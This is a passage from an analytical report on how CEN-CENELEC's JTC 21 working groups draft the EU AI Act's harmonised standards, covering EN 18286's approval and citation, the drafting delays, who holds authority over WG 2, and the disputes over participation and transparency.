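The logging draft shows how closely the standards depend on each other. It has three normative references, so a provider must follow the relevant parts of those documents to conform. Two are WG 2's standards on quality management and risk management, and the third is ISO/IEC 24970. None of the three was finished when CEN sent the logging draft to Enquiry in May 2026.

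The draft also copies definitions from all three. For example, WG 4 took "harm", "hazard" and "hazardous situation" from WG 2's risk management draft. A note under "harm" refers the reader to definition 3.2.1 for "AI system", but in the logging draft definition 3.2.1 is "biometric probe". WG 4 presumably copied the number from WG 2's text along with the note. An editor will no doubt correct this, but if WG 2 changes the meaning of "hazard" after the Enquiry, WG 4 will have to revisit the requirements that depend on it.

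The other groups' standards depend on WG 2's work more than it depends on theirs. WG 2's draft quality management standard has no normative references, and it refers to the annex on fundamental rights only for information. A company can therefore apply it before the other standards exist.

By December 2025 a task group in JTC 21's WG 1 had planned a "technical coherence forum" to look for inconsistencies, gaps and overlaps between the groups' drafts. The forum was to compare terminology and use specific examples, much like the recruitment case above, to check how provisions pass from one project to another. Individual experts also provide some coordination. In August 2024 Adam Leon Smith was editing both WG 2's quality management standard and the logging standard in WG 3, and Michael van Hartskamp was editing the standards on datasets and bias.

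WG 1 has also produced two overviews of the standards' architecture. The first, which went to a ballot in early 2024, set out how CEN and CENELEC would answer the Commission's request. The second is a technical report for providers of high-risk systems, begun in October 2025 and now numbered TR 18347. It explains how the harmonised standards relate to each other and to the Act, and gives an overview of the main terms. According to DIN's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, the report contains no requirements or guidance and brings no presumption of conformity.

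The overview should help the company with the recruitment tool find the right documents. It cannot settle a contradiction between them, because it is not binding. WG 1 also meant it to give companies an early idea of the standards' structure and content in case the standards were late. That would have been most useful in early 2026, when WG 1 expected to send the overview to Enquiry, but in July 2026 Portail Qualité still listed it as under development.

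### When one group finishes first

The groups have progressed at different speeds. EN 18286, on quality management, became a harmonised standard while WG 2's risk management draft was still open for comment in Germany. The German edition of WG 3's draft on bias is dated November 2026. WG 5 had to rewrite its cybersecurity draft in late 2025, after the Commission found that the draft did not yet meet the conditions for a harmonised standard.

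A provider therefore has a presumption of conformity for its quality management system but no harmonised standard for the risk management process inside it. The provider can design that process from the draft but may have to change it later. Its procedures for data, logging and security may also conflict with the later standards. Revising them would cost money and might require the provider to repeat part of its conformity assessment.

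WG 4 cannot safely complete the logging standard until WG 2 has settled the risk management text, because a provider needs WG 2's process to know which logging requirements apply. A delay in WG 2 can therefore hold up WG 4 even after WG 4 has finished its own drafting.

JTC 21 could have avoided some of this by waiting to publish the standards as a set, but that would probably have been worse. A quality management system takes a company a long time to build, and the standard for it can be used on its own. Providers also have some time left, since the Act, which the EU amended in 2026, takes full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The case for waiting is stronger for risk management and logging, where WG 4's requirements depend directly on WG 2's definitions.

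## Who directs WG 2 and who can overrule it

A late draft in WG 2 can hold up the other groups, so it matters who can hurry WG 2 along, change its text or reject it. Several bodies share these powers, and none has all of them.

### The levels of authority

| Who | Can | Cannot |
|---|---|---|
| WG 2's experts | Write and revise drafts | Start a project without JTC 21's approval |
| WG 2's convenor | Judge when a draft is ready for Enquiry | Depart from JTC 21's specifications |
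| JTC 21 plenary | Set WG 2's tasks, appoint its convenor, disband it | Give a standard legal effect |
| Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC | Hold back new projects, shorten the procedure | Give a standard legal effect |
| National members | Appoint experts, comment and vote on drafts | Give a standard legal effect |
| European Commission | Request standards, attend meetings, cite a standard or refuse to | Vote, or write the standard |

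Under CEN's rules for working groups, WG 2's experts act "in a personal capacity" and do not formally represent anyone, although national members or organisations with observer status appoint them. CEN asks them to know their country's position in the parent committee. If DIN appoints an engineer from a software company, for example, she is supposed to give her own best advice and stay in touch with DIN. In most cases, the company pays her salary.

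JTC 21 appoints the convenor for up to six years and can extend the term by up to three years at a time. The convenor decides whether a draft is ready for Enquiry, partly by judging how far the experts agree on it. CEN's description of the post specifies no number of votes for this, so a convenor has some room to proceed despite a few objections or to keep negotiating. The European Commission wrote in its 12 February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman that Small Business Standards (SBS), which represents small companies in European standardisation, holds the convenorship of WG 2.

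In the plenary, each national member may send up to three delegates and has a vote. The Commission, ISO, IEC and organisations representing consumers and workers attend as non-voting observers, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Training for newly appointed TB Officers* (2026). JTC 21 probably gained some independence from the Technical Boards in February 2026, when CEN began letting the joint committees it leads decide for themselves whether to withdraw documents, remove a standard's link to legislation or request a second Formal Vote on a harmonised standard (CEN, 2026).

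The Commission's observers have more influence than their title suggests. Seven officials follow JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises how the Act is implemented. They attend plenaries, working groups and task groups and explain what the law requires, but they leave the drafting to the experts. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft harmonised standards and found problems with their level of detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together. WG 2's experts can ignore such advice, but the same officials later assess whether the Commission should cite the standard.

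The Commission says it is "not empowered to interfere in the drafting of the standards on substance" as long as a standard follows the law and the proper procedure. In practice, law and substance are hard to separate, because an official who tells WG 2 that its requirements are not detailed enough is commenting on both.

The Commission can also bypass WG 2. Article 41 of the AI Act lets it issue its own "common specifications", which could replace deficient standards. In February 2026 the Commission was not planning any, but said it would reconsider if the finished standards were unsatisfactory.

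### The chair of JTC 21

Sebastian Hallensleben chairs JTC 21 and is Chief Trust Officer at Resaro, a company that tests AI systems. The committee appoints its chair and the national delegations hold the votes, so he can steer its work but cannot decide for it. When convenors judge a draft ready for Enquiry, they release it to him and the secretariat. He also deals with disputes between the working groups and the levels above them, as in autumn 2025, when experts objected to an intervention by the Technical Boards.

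CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have published the length of his term. Bitkom's *AI Act Standardisation* (2025) lists him as chair on 17 September 2025. Informa Connect's *AI Regulation Forum* (2026), a speaker page for a September 2026 event, also lists him as chair. There is no sign of a successor, so he probably still held the post in December 2026, but the evidence is weak because organisers often write speaker profiles months before an event.

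### How EN 18286 passed through these levels

EN 18286, on quality management, is the only WG 2 standard that has gone from draft to citation under the AI Act. WG 2 agreed the draft unanimously on 14 October 2025, according to ETUC, and the Enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026.

DIN (2026) gives a later period, from 20 February to 20 April, for German comments. The two periods are probably separate steps. Comments that reached DIN in April would have come too late for the European Enquiry, but DIN could still have used them to decide how to vote in the next round.

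That vote closed on 11 June 2026. By then, the Technical Boards had allowed CEN and CENELEC to skip the Formal Vote on JTC 21's standards if the Enquiry went well. The catalogue entry for EN 18286 nevertheless records a vote on formal approval, so the national members seem to have voted on the standard twice.

Sources give several dates for what followed. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* says that the two organisations approved the standard in June, which must refer to the vote. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates the adoption to 12 July. The catalogue gives a publication date of 4 August, but this was a forecast, because the catalogue still described the standard as unpublished. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) reported on 24 July that the standard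 was out, so it was published in July, earlier than forecast.

The Commission cited the standard through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 "on the harmonised standards for high-risk AI systems", with effect from 14 October 2026. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026) gives 19 October, but that is the day the Commission announced the citation.

WG 2 took about a year to get from an approved project to an agreed draft, and the levels above it took exactly one more year to turn the draft into a harmonised standard. This was quicker than planned, since the catalogue entry for ELOT's copy listed a forecast publication date of the end of January 2027 when the draft went to Enquiry.

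### What the citation changed

Providers who follow EN 18286 now have a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act, on quality management, and possibly with part of Article 11, on technical documentation. Annex ZA defines the exact coverage. ETUC explains that every candidate harmonised standard must have such an annex, which matches the standard's contents to the provisions of the law.

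A provider could easily overestimate this coverage, because CEN and CENELEC say in their June notice that the standard also "addresses measures on risk management, human oversight, data quality, and cybersecurity". The Act's detailed requirements on these subjects are in other articles, which need their own standards.

Before citing a standard, the Commission checks it against a list of criteria agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Its own staff check AI standards, although it can hire outside consultants. One criterion is that requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not the company or its competence and resources. A quality management standard can hardly meet this criterion, because Article 17 is about the company. The Commission presumably read it loosely for EN 18286.

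Now that EN 18286 has been cited, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object if it thinks the standard does not fully satisfy the requirements it is supposed to cover. The Commission, which approved the standard, then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

The public also gained a right in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), when the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The Commission accepts that it must disclose any standard it has cited. Anyone should therefore be able to ask for the text of EN 18286, though not for the minutes of the meetings in which WG 2 wrote it.

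### The delays and the Technical Boards' measures

The target date for the standards moved from the end of 2024 to August 2025, and by April 2025 it was clear that CEN and CENELEC would miss that too. A Commission spokesperson told Kroet (2025, *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed*) that the Commission might offer companies "alternative solutions". Two months later, the Commission kept the August deadline in its new standardisation request. Its officials are unlikely to have expected JTC 21 to meet it, since they followed the committee's work closely.

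On 30 September 2025 the Technical Boards stopped registering new JTC 21 projects that were not directly linked to the Commission's request. A working group would first have to deal with the Enquiry comments on the standards the Commission wanted. This may have delayed the catalogue of risks that WG 2 had planned to start in 2026.

In mid-October, as well as allowing JTC 21 to skip the Formal Vote, the boards asked it to set up small drafting groups of already active experts to finish the six most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive these texts "for information and final comments".

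Some experts in the working groups raised concerns about the boards' decisions, and Hallensleben prepared a plan with the convenors and project leaders to take those concerns into account. The experts may have been concerned partly because a working group that gets a finished text for final comments has lost much of its control over it. They may also have worried that, without a Formal Vote, CEN and CENELEC could publish a standard that had changed a good deal since the national members voted on it in the Enquiry.

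The boards also had a reasonable case, because the deadline had passed and WG 2 was still working clause by clause through requests to reconsider the risk management draft. They also left the working groups a chance to comment. But the small groups are a particular risk for consumer and union organisations, which have few experts and may not be able to spare one for each group. Skipping the vote seems easier to defend than using the small groups, at least where the Enquiry produces few changes.

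The EU then postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, giving the late standards as a reason (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026). On 19 November 2025, according to ETUC, the Commission had presented a package to simplify the EU's digital rules. Parliament adopted the amendment to the Act on 16 June 2026 and the Council adopted it on 29 June. Most of the postponed rules would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026. By then EN 18286 had been out for a few weeks, and the Commission had not yet cited any standard under the Act.

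The postponement spared providers from working out the requirements without standards. It also means that drafting groups with no power over the law influenced when it would apply. WG 2 did not seek this influence, and the legislators could have kept the original date and relied on guidance or common specifications. But people waiting for protection from discriminatory recruitment tools now have to wait longer, partly because the committee was late with the standards.

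### Who takes part

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the writing of AI standards.

The Commission replied by citing a survey that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness had launched in March 2025. According to the survey, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the committee's experts, which would leave industry with less than half. But the results are on CEN and CENELEC's internal platform, so outsiders cannot see how many experts answered or who counted as independent. A self-employed consultant might count as independent while working mainly for a software company, which is why the campaigners wanted consultants to disclose their clients. The Commission holds no official figures, so neither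 side has shown publicly what industry's share is.

Counting members would not show how much influence each has, because a large company can pay someone to attend every meeting and read every draft, while an academic may have to do this in the evenings. The Commission also argues that industry should have a central role because the work is highly technical and companies are the main users of the standards. This is a good reason to have many engineers in WG 2, but a weaker reason to let them decide how a provider should weigh the rights of job applicants, who will never use the standard.

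The EU funds four organisations to represent other interests in standardisation: SBS for small companies, ANEC for consumers, ETUC for workers and ECOS for the environment. All four follow JTC 21, but none can vote in the plenary. ANEC has experts in every working group and, according to CEN-CENELEC's June notice, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. ETUC leads the inclusiveness task group, while ECOS seems only to monitor the work.

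SBS has the strongest position in WG 2 because it holds the convenorship. SBS and ETUC also started the inclusiveness task group in January 2023. The task group began in WG 2 before moving to WG 1, so WG 2 must have existed by early 2023. SBS's role is good evidence against the charge that big companies run everything. But small companies are providers too, so they share the large companies' interest in cheap compliance and may well disagree with ETUC or ANEC about how much a provider should have to document.

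EU grants help these organisations take part. On average, the EU gives ANEC €1.37 million a year, ECOS €833,000 and ETUC €366,000 for all their work on standards, of which AI is only a part. SBS received €1.65 million for specific projects. The Commission acknowledges that the length and cost of the process still make it hard for them to contribute. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), the Commission's October 2026 proposals for reforming European standardisation aim for a faster system with more representation of smaller companies. In WG 2, small companies are already better placed than consumers or workers.

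BEUC, the European consumer organisation, raises a more basic objection. Its *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) argues that the EU should not use standards to define ethical values or fundamental rights at all. The European Commission (2025) gave a partial answer in a letter to Corporate Europe Observatory. It called including fundamental rights in product safety law a "new challenge" and pointed out that far more experts on these rights are involved in the AI standards than in standards for other products.

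More experts may well improve the text, but BEUC is arguing about who should decide. WG 2 can reply that its risk management draft lets the provider set the limits, but BEUC would probably like that even less. Parliament and the member states could have avoided the problem by setting limits in the Act itself.

### The dispute over transparency

The complaint about secrecy centred on WG 2. In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the agendas and minutes of WG 2's meetings and for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts. The Commission answered in August that it held no such documents. CEN and CENELEC keep the papers on their own platform, which shows only the national body that appointed each expert.

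However, CEN must have more information than this, because under its rules for working groups, experts confirm their employer and any other sponsor when they sign the list of participants. CEN and CENELEC could therefore publish affiliations without collecting much new information. The obstacle is their own policy, including a code of conduct that limits what participants may reveal about one another.

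The Commission gave two main reasons for keeping the working documents closed. The first was that a draft has no legal effect until it is cited, so the public's right to see EU law does not yet apply, and anyone can comment during the Enquiry. The second was that disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. The commercial argument is somewhat persuasive for drafts, which the national bodies sell (DIN charges from €149.80 for its edition of the EN 18286 draft), but much less so for minutes and lists of participants, which nobody sells. The Enquiry shows the public what WG 2 proposes, but not who argued for a clause or which alternatives the group rejected.

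In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out that the Court had ruled only on finished standards and had left open whether the public interest might also require access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked whether the Commission had any legal means to make the standards bodies more open.

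Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) credits the Commission with concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and with a meaningful review of each standard before approval. She also noted its work to involve more of civil society. Two days later, the European Ombudsman announced her suggestions for more transparency, which the Commission is not obliged to follow.

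The decision rejects the charge that the Commission failed in its duties, but supports the campaigners' call for more openness. If the Commission wants to act on the decision, it could start with the standardisation request. The current request already requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have involved small companies and civil society. In the next one, the Commission could ask them to publish who sits in each working group and who pays those members.
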